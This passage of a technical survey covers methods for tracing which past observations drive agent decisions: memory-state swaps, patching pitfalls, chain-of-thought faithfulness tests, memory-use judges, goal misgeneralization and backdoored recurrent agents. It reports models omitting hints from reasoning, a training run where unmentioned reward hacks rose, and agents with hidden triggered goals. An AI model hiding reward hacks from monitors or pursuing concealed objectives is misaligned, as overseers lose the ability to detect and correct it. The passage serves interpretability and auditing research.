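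If an agent's memory did work this way, a probe for a fact could fail even though the fact had shaped the memory. A robot that saw ice on the left path and one that saw a hole there could end up in the same memory state, if the ice and the hole made going left equally bad. The memory state would also depend on the agent's objective, so two agents with the same history and beliefs but different objectives would store different gradients. This could help an investigator look for a hidden objective, but they would have to work out what the gradient should be under each candidate objective.

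### Swapping memory states

A probe leaves open whether the agent uses what it has stored, and a memory-state swap tests this directly. Researchers who study language models call the same operation activation patching or an interchange intervention. With the cue agent, it takes four steps:

1. Run one episode with a left cue and another with a right cue, and pause both at the end of step 5.
2. Save the hidden state from each episode.
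3. Load the left-cue state into the right-cue episode, and the right-cue state into the left-cue episode.
4. Let both episodes continue to step 10.

The agent that saw a left cue now turns right, and the agent that saw a right cue turns left. Each agent follows the cue in the state it received, so the hidden state at step 5 contained the information that determines the turn.

The investigator also needs control swaps. Swapping states between two left-cue episodes should change nothing, which checks that the interruption alone doesn't change the turn. Swapping states between two left-cue episodes with opposite lamps shows whether anything the agent stored about the lamp affects the turn, and here both agents still turn left. An LSTM's hidden state consists of two vectors, and the investigator has to swap both.

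When an agent's hidden state is its only link to the past, the result of a complete swap is predictable. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves the corresponding result for language models. Replacing a set of states has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input if the states form a complete cut, meaning that every route from the input to the output passes through them. A complete swap is most informative when it fails to have this effect, because the information must then be somewhere else. In the note variant, where the agent acts on its own written copy of the cue, swapping hidden states at step 5 leaves both turns unchanged, while swapping the notes reverses them.

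### Narrowing down where the information is

Swapping only part of the state can show where the information is stored. If one unit of the cue agent's hidden state holds the cue, swapping that unit reverses the turn and swapping any other has no effect. Testing units one at a time can miss the cue if it is spread across several units. Suppose three units each hold +1 for a left cue and −1 for a right cue, and the agent turns left if their sum is positive. After a left cue, swapping one unit lowers the sum from 3 to 1, so the agent still turns left. Swapping any two lowers it to −1, so the agent turns right.

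Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found a similar problem in trained networks. The networks read between 1 and 20 symbols, then had to produce the same number of responses. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units visibly followed the count. Swapping both units' values between sequences produced the right number of responses in only 39.9% of trials, and the errors had no consistent pattern.

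Distributed alignment search, which learns which combinations of units to swap, gave better results. It transforms the state into new coordinates, swaps some of them, and adjusts the transformation until the network behaves as if the count had changed. A single learned coordinate transferred the count in 82.6% of trials. But a successful swap doesn't identify a unique mechanism. On one version of the task, a flexible form of the method succeeded more than 95% of the time for two different programs, one with a single counter that goes up and then down and the other with two separate counters. Each program's variables can be calculated from the other's in a simple way, so the network's state could be matched to either.

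Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, swapped parts of the memory of a maze-running agent. The agent was a GRU that saw only the 3 × 3 squares around it in a 10 × 10 maze and kept its memory between attempts at a maze. It typically took about 250 steps to settle on the best path when it started with a blank memory, and about 50 when it was given a hidden state from a run that had already settled.

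They then identified the combinations of units that correlated most strongly with the shape of the agent's paths. The agent still took about 50 steps when they kept only these combinations and filled the rest of the state with random noise, but it took about 250 again when they randomized only these combinations. These results locate the remembered route within the state but don't connect it to any particular observation. Taking the donor state from a maze that differs by one wall could make that connection.

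In a transformer, the latest internal state may not hold the memory. Grant and colleagues found that small transformers solved the counting task by recalculating the count from the earlier symbols at every step. An investigator therefore has to look at the states at every earlier position in the context.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* changed the inputs and internal states of MemoryDT, a three-layer decision transformer that predicts an agent's next action from its history and a target reward. The agent sees a ball or a key at the start, walks down a corridor, and must go to the matching object at the end. In one situation where the model was undecided between turning left and right, changing the first object from a key to a ball moved the difference between the two actions' scores from −0.07 to −8.3, a strong preference for right.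 Patching the internal states at each position showed that information went straight from the one frame that contained the object to the position where the model chose its action. Patching the target reward gave results that the researcher couldn't explain.

In one of the four layouts, MemoryDT sometimes turned around and looked at the first object again before choosing. Patching the old frame could miss this kind of reliance, because the agent gets the information from the environment a second time.

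### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The player sees the whole board, so a Sokoban agent's memory is more the result of earlier computation on its observations than a record of them.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a convolutional LSTM with 1.29 million weights, which keeps a set of hidden values for every square of the board. They trained linear probes to predict the direction in which a box would next leave each square. The probes predicted box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

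To find out whether the network used this plan, they edited the hidden state so that the probe would read a different direction. For a probe with weights p, the smallest edit that raises its output to a chosen value α is:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

They also set the probe's outputs for the other directions to zero, then checked whether the agent's behaviour followed the edit. The table compares how well each probe predicted the future with how often its edits worked.

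| What the probe reads | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure for a box counts an edit as successful if the agent follows any of the three alternative directions. Taufeeque and colleagues added it because the agent tended to resist pushes that would get a box stuck. The third row shows that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the agent uses the information it reads. The probe for the next box predicted better than the probe for the agent's direction, but its edits worked less often.

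Edits could hold the agent to one of two equally good plans. When the experimenters imposed a worse plan and then stopped editing, the network usually formed and followed a better one. They had edited only one square, so they suspect that the rest of the hidden state still contained the original plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar edits on handmade levels. Adding the network's representation of "never" to squares along a shortcut changed the route that a probe read from the network's memory.

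Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of values covering the board. In many of them, a high value on a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction, so researchers can read the plan without a probe. The network starts short path segments next to boxes and targets, and its weights extend them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles create negative values that spread back along a path and erase it. If two directions compete on a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression, two equally good plans both stayed active.

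They also tested which channels carry information from one step to the next. At every step, they set the old values of some channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the latest observation. Doing this to the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

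The 2025 paper concludes that the earlier probes had found a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because they gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. The results for the agent's own moves support this, since direct edits to the channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on the probe. For boxes the gap is small, at 86.3% and 82.5%, and the error ranges overlap. Edits to one group of channels worked 99.7% of the time, but these channels hold only the next action, so changing them is close to changing the output.

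Training penalized every step, and the agent usually takes the shorter of two paths, but its plan doesn't represent this preference directly. The values along a path don't get weaker as it gets longer. The agent favors the shorter path because that path's two ends meet first, and the experimenters used this to make it take the longer one. A probe for a stored distance penalty in these values could therefore find nothing, although the agent behaves as if distance were penalized.

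### Turning memory into a finite-state machine

Another way to read a hidden state is to reduce it to a limited number of distinct states. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, trained small networks to compress each hidden state and observation into units that can only be −1, 0 or 1. They inserted these networks into the agent, recorded its play, and drew a diagram of which memory state follows which. Each memory state has one action.

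For the cue agent, the diagram would split after the cue into two branches that stay separate until the turn. At step 4, both lamps would lead to the same next state, which would show directly that the agent discards the lamp. This conclusion depends on the compression, which could erase a small difference that the original network uses.

Danesh and colleagues applied the method to seven Atari games and three control tasks. They looked for decision points, the memory states from which different observations lead to different next states, and then removed all but one branch at each to see whether performance suffered. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, including all 43 in the Ms. Pac-Man agent and all 102 in the Space Invaders agent. The pruned Atari agents play a fixed sequence of actions and ignore the screen. In the control tasks,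 some decision points had to stay.

The original agents may still have used the screen, even though pruning showed that the score didn't depend on observations. The games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of actions works every time. Before pruning, the Space Invaders agent responded to observations at 102 decision points. The Boxing agent had no decision points even before pruning, but its diagram had 1,274 memory states and 1,270 observations, so nearly every observation was new. A diagram built from recorded play can't show what the agent would have done after an observation that never occurred, so testing that requires altering the screen.

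### When edits mislead

A partial swap can create a memory state that the agent would never reach on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) with states that fill a circle of radius r. If one state is at (r, 0) and another at (0, r), taking one coordinate from each can give (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle. They prove that, for almost any shape, swapping coordinates eventually produces a state outside it.

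An unnatural state is harmless if the later layers ignore its unusual features. But in another of their examples, an edit meant to move a state from class B to class A works only by activating a unit that no natural state activates. The network gives the expected answer, so the experimenter wrongly concludes that the edit worked through the network's usual computation.

An investigator can check an edited state by measuring how far it is from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, records the mean and spread of natural activations and flags an edited one if its distance from the mean, scaled by the spread, is more than 2. It treats a flagged edit as suspect if the edit also produces at least a tenth of the original difference in output. A fixed threshold of 2 is too strict for a large state, because natural states with 100 independent, normally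 distributed units are on average about 10 from the mean by this measure. The investigator can instead set the threshold from natural states that weren't used to calculate the mean and spread.

Researchers can also make the edits more natural. Grant and colleagues trained a distributed alignment search to produce states close to the average of natural states with the intended values. In a synthetic test, this cut the distance between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while the edits still worked more than 99% of the time. In the maze study, replacing the random noise with values from another maze would be a similar improvement. It would also show whether the agent heads for the other maze's goal.

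An edit can also change an agent's decision through a route the agent doesn't normally use, without looking unusual. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion, which a small version of the cue agent can reproduce. Let a left cue be +1 and a right cue −1. Units A and C copy the cue, unit B is always 0, and the agent turns left if C + 2B is positive. A does not affect the turn, so the agent normally relies on C. Suppose an investigator takes a right-cue episode and replaces the state's component along the direction that weights A and B equally with the same component from a left-cue episode. This raises both A and B by 1. C + 2B changes from −1 to 1 and the agent turns left, although C still holds the right cue.

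Removing the disconnected unit A from the mix and repeating the swap tests for the illusion. This leaves only B, which is 0 in both episodes, so the swap now does nothing. If the swap had still had an effect, that would have been evidence against the illusion.

Methods that learn which part of the state to swap are especially likely to exaggerate that part's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that swapping a direction learned by distributed alignment search in a small language model changed the output about three times as much as replacing the whole state did. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state must have had about twice the full effect in the opposite direction. When they trained the method to match the effect of the whole state instead of rewarding larger effects, most of the excess disappeared.

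It is therefore useful to compare a partial swap with a complete swap at the same step, and a part with a larger effect than the whole needs explaining. This comparison wouldn't catch the illusion in the example, because swapping the mix of A and B has an effect of 2, the same as the complete swap. Testing the other parts would catch it, because swapping C alone also has an effect of 2 and swapping the remaining direction has an effect of −2.

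When information is spread over many units, the reverse test is also needed, which swaps everything except the suspected part. If the turn still reverses, the agent has another copy of the information, or the information reaches the decision by another route.

Finally, an edit that looks harmless in one situation can change behaviour in another. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, an edited state produces the intended class until a separate context signal passes 0.75, then switches to a third class. Natural states don't switch until the signal reaches 1. Nobody can test every context, but repeating the edit with different later observations can catch some of these cases.

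## What agents and outside judges say was used

Agents built on language models can describe their own decisions. Most write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and some cite sources or list the memories they applied. An investigator can also show the transcript to a second model and ask which memories the agent acted on. All of these statements about what a decision relied on are testimony. Testimony doesn't test what the decision relied on the way a deletion or a memory-state swap does, so researchers have to check it on cases where they already know the answer.

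### Planted hints

Researchers usually create such a case by planting a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the experimenters asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with an added sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a different option. If the model switched to that option, they treated the hint as the cause and checked whether the model acknowledged it in its reasoning.

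Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. It used six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggested answer or an answer in the question's metadata. In these tests, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

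Those two models date from early 2025. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with downloadable weights, and acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The evidence for the newest closed models is less exact. The news site TNW (2026) reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight.

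The percentages also depend on how researchers score a mention. On the 10,276 cases where a hint had changed the answer, three scoring methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about a user's opinion, agreement between methods fell as low as 0.06 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It matters even more whether researchers search the reasoning or the final answer. Young's keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning but 28.6% of the final answers. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgment, though final answers may just be short and leave out most of the reasoning.

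A single pair of answers is also weak evidence that the hint caused the switch. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a better measurement, which runs each question 200 or 500 times under each condition. With 500 runs, the standard error of the difference between conditions is at most about 3 percentage points. Suppose a model picks an option in 40% of runs without a hint and 60% with it. If the hint never pushes the model away from that option, it caused the choice in only a third of the hinted runs where the model picked that option. In the other two thirds, the model would have picked it anyway, so an explanation that omits the hint isn't a false account.

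A mention doesn't prove reliance either, because a model can repeat a hint that had no influence on it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* therefore warns against checking only whether the hint's words appear. Models can also name a hint and still obscure its role. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) followed one model through several stages of training, using hints that gave an answer and a "success rate" of 0.73. After one stage, the model used its reasoning to work backward to the planted answer. Some other responses contained the planted letter and no reasoning.

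As that paper's title indicates, reasoning should be more informative when a model can't use a fact without working something out. An agent has to do that to calculate a refund from last month's exchange rate, but not to copy a planted letter. Tests with planted letters may therefore underestimate how often an agent's reasoning reveals its use of an old observation. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports differences depending on where and how a cue arrives, so a rate measured for hints in the question may not hold for facts retrieved from an external store.

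### When training penalizes the reasoning

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task properly, accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

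If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The model still disclosed most hacks but used far fewer of the expected words, so anyone counting those words would have concluded that hacking had dropped by more than half.

The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. One comparison can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Still, an agent's not mentioning an old observation is weak evidence that the agent didn't use it, and weaker still if training ever penalized the agent for mentioning such things. An investigator therefore needs to know how the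 agent was trained, and a mention rate from one version of a model may not apply to the next.

Long trajectories are less help in catching omitted reasons than they would be if omissions were independent, because a model that has learned to omit one kind of reason will probably omit it every time. If each hack had an independent 36.4% chance of going unmentioned, five hacks in a row would all go unmentioned only 0.6% of the time.

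Training can also make models more likely to name the hints they use. *CRoS* (2026) gives examples in which two trained versions of a model both switched to the same wrong answer because of a hint, and only the version trained with the paper's method named the hint. Such training would be most useful if it didn't also lead models to name hints they hadn't used, but the planted-hint design can't detect that error when it scores only the answers that changed.

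### Memories delivered and memories acted on

Outside judges can look for evidence in the agent's actions as well as in its reasoning. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, present MemUse, a system in which a judge model follows each memory from the moment it enters the agent's context to the end of the task. The judge rates whether the memory was relevant, accurate and new to the agent. It then assigns one of five labels for influence:

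- **Acted on:** the agent took an action that used something specific to the memory, credited the memory for an action, or changed direction to follow it immediately after receiving it.
- **Selected:** the agent used a preview only to open the full entry, which the judge then assesses separately.
- **Referenced:** the agent mentioned the memory, but no action followed from it.
- **Undetermined:** the record can't separate the memory from another source of the same information.
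- **None:** a complete reading found no influence.

When the agent acted on a memory, the judge also decides whether the result helped, did harm or made no difference. A program accepts the labels only after checking that the judge has read the required steps in full.

An example in the judge's instructions shows how much depends on what came before. In it, the agent receives a memory at step 6 saying that a function needs a delay between retries, and it adds the delay at step 7.

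| What the agent did at step 4 | Influence of the memory |
|---|---|
| Planned to add a delay | None |
| Asked whether the retries need a delay | Undetermined |
| Printed the code, which has no delay | Acted on |

These labels don't fully show whether the agent relied on the memory. In the last row, a capable agent might have added the delay without the memory, as noted in the instructions. In the first row, the agent might have dropped its plan if the memory hadn't arrived. Xu and colleagues accept this limit and describe the verdict as observed behaviour, not a counterfactual effect.

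MemUse was applied to 8,000 runs of a coding agent on 500 software-repair tasks. MemGovern supplies cards written from past GitHub discussions, Mem0 extracts memories from the agent's earlier conversations, and TencentDB Agent Memory adds general principles and procedures learned from earlier tasks. The table combines two nearly identical versions of Mem0.

| Memory system | Entries judged | Relevant | Acted on | Helped | Harmed | No effect or unclear |
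|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGovern | 21,270 | 1,247 | 112 | 84 | 10 | 18 |
| Mem0 | 93,624 | 1,142 | 281 | 194 | 4 | 83 |
| TencentDB | 57,300 | 4,118 | 321 | 143 | 2 | 176 |

The agent acted on only 714 of 172,194 memory entries, or 0.4%. It left 51% to 80% of the relevant entries unused, depending on the configuration. This fits the task results, where every configuration solved 72.7% to 73.4% of tasks, compared with 73.0% without memory. A run's success was a poor guide to whether its memories had helped, since 23.2% of runs with helpful memory use failed and 5 of the 16 with harmful use succeeded.

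The reverse comparison gives less support for the labels. In 71 runs with memory, the agent solved a task it had failed in all four runs without memory, but the judge counted no memory as acted on in 64 of those 71 runs. Chance could explain this, since any two sets of runs without memory also differed by about 18 tasks in each direction. But the judge may also have missed some influence, and the labels don't show which explanation is correct.

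The rules make some kinds of influence hard to detect. TencentDB's general principles reached the agent in 1,996 runs. The judge found them relevant in all of these runs, but found that the agent acted on them in only 9. Advice such as "run the tests" matches what a coding agent does anyway, so the judge needs a specific detail to link an action to the advice. If the principles made the agent slightly more careful at every step, the label would still be "none". A hidden objective could easily influence the agent in the same diffuse way.

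Xu and colleagues used a single judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and gave it the correct fix for each task. They don't report its agreement with a second judge and haven't measured its agreement with people. The program sent answers that failed its checks back to the judge for revision, and labels changed in only 17 of the 809 revised answers. This suggests that the judge is consistent, but it could still be making the same mistake repeatedly.

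### Memories linked to their source

Even a correct "acted on" label identifies only the stored entry, not the observations behind it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiTrace, a memory that links each lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the full record of that run. WikiTrace never merges or deletes lessons, so an investigator can trace any lesson back to the original observations.

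In one case, an agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp. Its memory, built by an earlier system called ExpeL, held a rule that such tasks end once the object is beside the lit lamp. The agent turned on the lamp, left the vase on the desk and declared the task done, but it should have picked the vase up. The rule contradicts the run it came from, in which the task continued until the agent picked up the object.

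Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures, across five memory methods, on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failure with a successful run and found the first turn where the two runs diverged in a way that led to the failure. It could attribute the failure to a memory only if the agent's reasoning referred to that memory, or if the agent followed the memory's steps where the successful run had done something else. The judge had to support its verdict with exact quotations, which a program checked.

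| Cause of the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The memory was wrong | 70 |
| A sound memory, applied outside its scope | 41 |
| A sound memory, misread or misused | 45 |
| The agent passed over a better memory | 28 |
| No link to a memory | 171 |

The first four causes make up 52% of the failures. Some of these failures might have happened without memory too. When the experimenters reran the agent with no memory, it failed 9.7% of the time on tasks it had solved in most of its earlier runs. The experimenters say their labels describe the agent's stated reasoning, not what produced the outcome.

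Two judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, labeled 508 occasions when the WikiTrace agent opened a past run. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.77 on why the agent opened the run and 0.63 on what it was looking for. It was lowest, at 0.46, on what the run contributed to the agent's next actions, which is the label closest to reliance. The experimenters added a third judge, Claude Opus 5.5, and took the majority label, but 46 cases still had no majority. Even high agreement wouldn't prove the labels accurate, because all the judges read the same reasoning and would all miss a reason that the agent left out.

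By the majority labels, an opened run changed the agent's plan in 43% of the episodes where the agent opened one. When the plan changed, WikiTrace scored 8.3 points higher than the same agent with the same lessons but no access to past runs. The lead was 4.4 points when the plan stayed the same. This difference may not come from the evidence the agent read, because WikiTrace also did better in episodes where it opened nothing. Its prompt was different, and the agent reported using fewer lessons.

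### How far to trust testimony

Testimony takes little computation compared with the other methods. MemUse needed about five model calls to judge each delivery, and it followed the consequences to the end of the run. The long follow-up matters because 11% of the memories that the agent acted on first influenced an action at least five steps after they arrived. Testimony can also supply reasons. In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, an agent ordered the socks that a contact had requested by text, then sent an unnecessary reply because "the memory item suggests responding". A leave-one-out score could show that the reply depended on the memory, but not that the agent had misjudged when the advice applied.

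In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's researchers argue that a model's reasoning doesn't have to be fully faithful, as long as it lets a monitor tell what matters about the model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, take a similar position and credit Google DeepMind's alignment team with moving the field away from the belief that reasoning is often unfaithful. That standard is reasonable for catching known kinds of misbehaviour, but less so for finding which of a thousand old observations shaped a decision, because a monitor can't check for a reason that nobody has thought of and the agent doesn't mention.

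Untested citations have the same weakness. An agent can cite a document that supports its answer but that it didn't need, and it may have chosen the document after the answer. SelfCite, whose necessity and sufficiency tests appeared earlier, avoids this by rewarding citations based on how removing the cited text affects the answer.

### Settling a disputed label

The same idea can settle a dispute about a judge's label. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) checks explanations with counterfactual experiments, which could also be applied to the memory in the retry example. In the version labeled "undetermined", the agent asked whether the retries need a delay, received the memory and then added one. The investigator first decides to measure whether the agent adds a delay to that function, then restarts the agent at step 6, where the memory arrives, 20 times with the memory and 20 times with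 an unrelated one of similar length.

If the agent adds the delay in 18 of 20 runs with the memory and 4 of 20 without it, the decision relied on the memory. If the counts are 18 and 17, the agent would usually have added the delay anyway, and 20 runs of each kind are too few to show whether the memory had a smaller effect.

This check can fail unless the investigator removes every copy of the memory and the agent writes its reasoning again. Mem0 and TencentDB repeated about four fifths of their deliveries, so a memory may appear more than once. Old reasoning left in place works like the cue agent's note and hides the effect of removing the memory.

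The reasoning needs a separate test, in which the investigator changes the reasoning but leaves the memory as it was. Young describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes. How much this changed the answers varied by task. If an agent does the same thing whatever the change to its reasoning, the reasoning did not help produce the decision.

Disputes arise only where someone already suspects a problem, so the investigator should also run the check on a random sample of memories labeled "none". Testing all 172,194 entries with 40 runs each would take almost seven million partial runs, but a few hundred entries would give a rough estimate of how often the judge misses real reliance. For that estimate to hold, the sample must also include general advice like TencentDB's principles, and the investigator must measure more than one action.

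## Testing for objectives carried across time

Knowing which old observation a decision relied on doesn't show what the agent was pursuing. Suppose the cue agent's cue is a picture of the junction, and in every logged episode the picture shows a reward on one side with a lever beside it. One agent might remember which side the reward is on, while another remembers which side the lever is on. Both turn the same way in every logged episode, so any method that scores whole observations gives them identical scores. For each agent, the picture carries 1 bit about the turn, deleting the picture halves the turn's probability, and swapping memory states between a left episode and a right one reverses both turns.

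The agents act differently only if the picture shows the reward on one side and the lever on the other. An investigator with the weights can sometimes predict this by scoring parts of the picture separately, because the lever's pixels affect only the lever seeker. Such a score measures the effect of changing the lever while the reward stays where it is. Log statistics can't isolate that effect, because the reward and the lever are always on the same side in the log.

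An attribution describes a single decision, so it can't show an agent's objective, which appears only over many decisions. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, say that a language model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings, including settings that didn't occur in training. By that definition, logs of ordinary episodes can't establish which objective each cue agent has, no matter how many episodes they include.

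### Situations in which two goals disagree

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on nearly the same example in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their Cheese on a Dish environment, a mouse in a maze earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which usually lies on a dish. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is best at reaching the dish is also best at reaching the cheese. Most mazes where the cheese is away from the dish are distinguishing, because a mouse that heads for the dish can miss the cheese.

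Training can provably leave an agent with the wrong goal when few mazes separate the cheese from the dish. Let α be the share of training mazes that do, and let returns range from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes for the dish loses at most α on average. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, it can end with this mouse. In the experiments, ordinary training on random mazes produced cheese seekers once about 1% of mazes separated the cheese from the dish. Two other environments needed about 10%. These agents had no recurrent memory, so the experiments test which goal an agent learns, not how it carries that goal across time.

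Situations that separate the intended goal from a wrong one are as rare in training logs as they were in training, so the logs are least informative for the agents most likely to have learned the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods in which an adversary selects levels where the agent's return falls furthest below the best possible return. These methods usually found the rare distinguishing levels and used them more often, which in many cases prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal. An investigator could run a similar search on a trained agent without first guessing its goal. But the search needs a reliable measure of the intended reward and a way to generate distinguishing levels. In an environment with keys and chests, the most flexible adversary estimated the best possible return inaccurately and did worse than random level selection.

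Guessing the goal in advance can be hard. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, an agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a simpler case, in which an agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. The agent runs to the end and typically ignores a coin in the middle.

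### Objectives that wait for a condition

An agent can also have a goal that it pursues only after a particular observation. For example, a third cue agent seeks the reward unless a bell rings at step 2, in which case it seeks the lever. The reward and the lever are on opposite sides in every episode, so the bell always reverses the turn. This makes the bell's effect as easy as possible to detect with log statistics.

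If the bell never rings in the log, its series is constant and carries no information. The transfer entropy from the bell to the turn is exactly 0, and so is the Granger measure F, because the regression's intercept already accounts for a constant. If the bell rings in 1 episode in 1,000, the transfer entropy can't exceed the entropy of the bell itself:

−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits

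The bell completely determines its episode, but it can't score above this limit, and it reaches the limit only if the investigator conditions on the picture. On its own, the bell scores 0 because left and right turns are equally common with and without it. Each cue in the exclusive-or variant also scores 0 on its own. Papadopoulos and Psannis found false links of about 0.012 bits between learners that had never interacted, so a value of 0.011 wouldn't stand out in a log where behaviour drifts.

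Averaging across episodes hides the one with the bell. The local value in that episode is log₂ 1,000, or almost 10 bits, while in every other episode it is about 0.001 bits. An investigator could look for individual decisions that were very improbable given what usually predicts them, and read those episodes. But with only one such episode, anything else unusual about it explains the turn just as well as the bell does.

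Gradients can be just as uninformative. Suppose the probability of going for the lever is sigmoid(20z − 10), where z is the loudness of the bell from 0 to 1. This probability rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as z goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at z = 0 is only 0.0009. Integrated gradients also gives the bell an attribution of 0 in a quiet episode if silence is the baseline. Removing past observations doesn't reveal the dependence on the bell either, because a quiet episode has no bell to remove, so the investigator would have to insert one.

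A memory-state swap needs a donor episode in which the bell rang, and a probe needs such episodes too. Some goals, like the Sokoban agent's preference for short paths, may also have no stored counterpart for a probe to read. An agent's testimony might describe the condition even if the agent never encountered it. But training can teach an agent to leave such things out of its testimony, as it did with the unmentioned shortcuts in Google's training run.

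A network's weights may also show that it responds to a condition that hasn't occurred yet. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a programme that tested detectors for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular signal, the trigger. One detector computed simple statistics of each network's weights, such as means and norms, and gave them to a classifier trained on networks labelled as clean or backdoored. On reinforcement-learning agents, it had a 99% chance of ranking a backdoored agent as more suspicious than a clean one in one round and a 95% chance in another. Another detector, which used gradients on ordinary observations, scored 100% in two rounds. So gradients can help identify a suspicious agent even when they don't help explain its decisions.

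These detectors need similar agents with known backdoors, and nobody has such agents for an objective that arose by accident. The report also found that detection from weights tends to get harder as networks grow. A positive result identifies a suspicious agent, but not the observation that would trigger it or what it would do afterward.

### Recurrent agents with a planted second goal

In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) built an agent much like the one with the bell. The agent, an LSTM, crossed a grid with holes and saw only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. Normally it went to a destination at the top right. If a coloured patch appeared in its view for a single step, it went to the top left instead, even though the patch never reappeared.

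The agent would have looked competent in ordinary testing. On 15 × 15 grids with 15 holes and no patch, it reached the intended destination in 95.9% of trials, compared with 98.6% for a clean agent. With the patch, it reached the other destination in 97.6% of trials.

The experimenters then compared the agents' memory states over 350 runs with and without the patch. Some units didn't react to the patch, and others reacted briefly and returned to normal. Some units stayed outside their normal range for a long time, but only in the backdoored agent. When the experimenters changed those units by hand, the agent switched from either destination to the other and avoided holes as well as before. This is fairly direct evidence that a memory state can carry a goal separately from the skills that serve it. But the two destinations were always in the same corners, so the result doesn't show whether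 the agent was seeking the destination itself or the corner.

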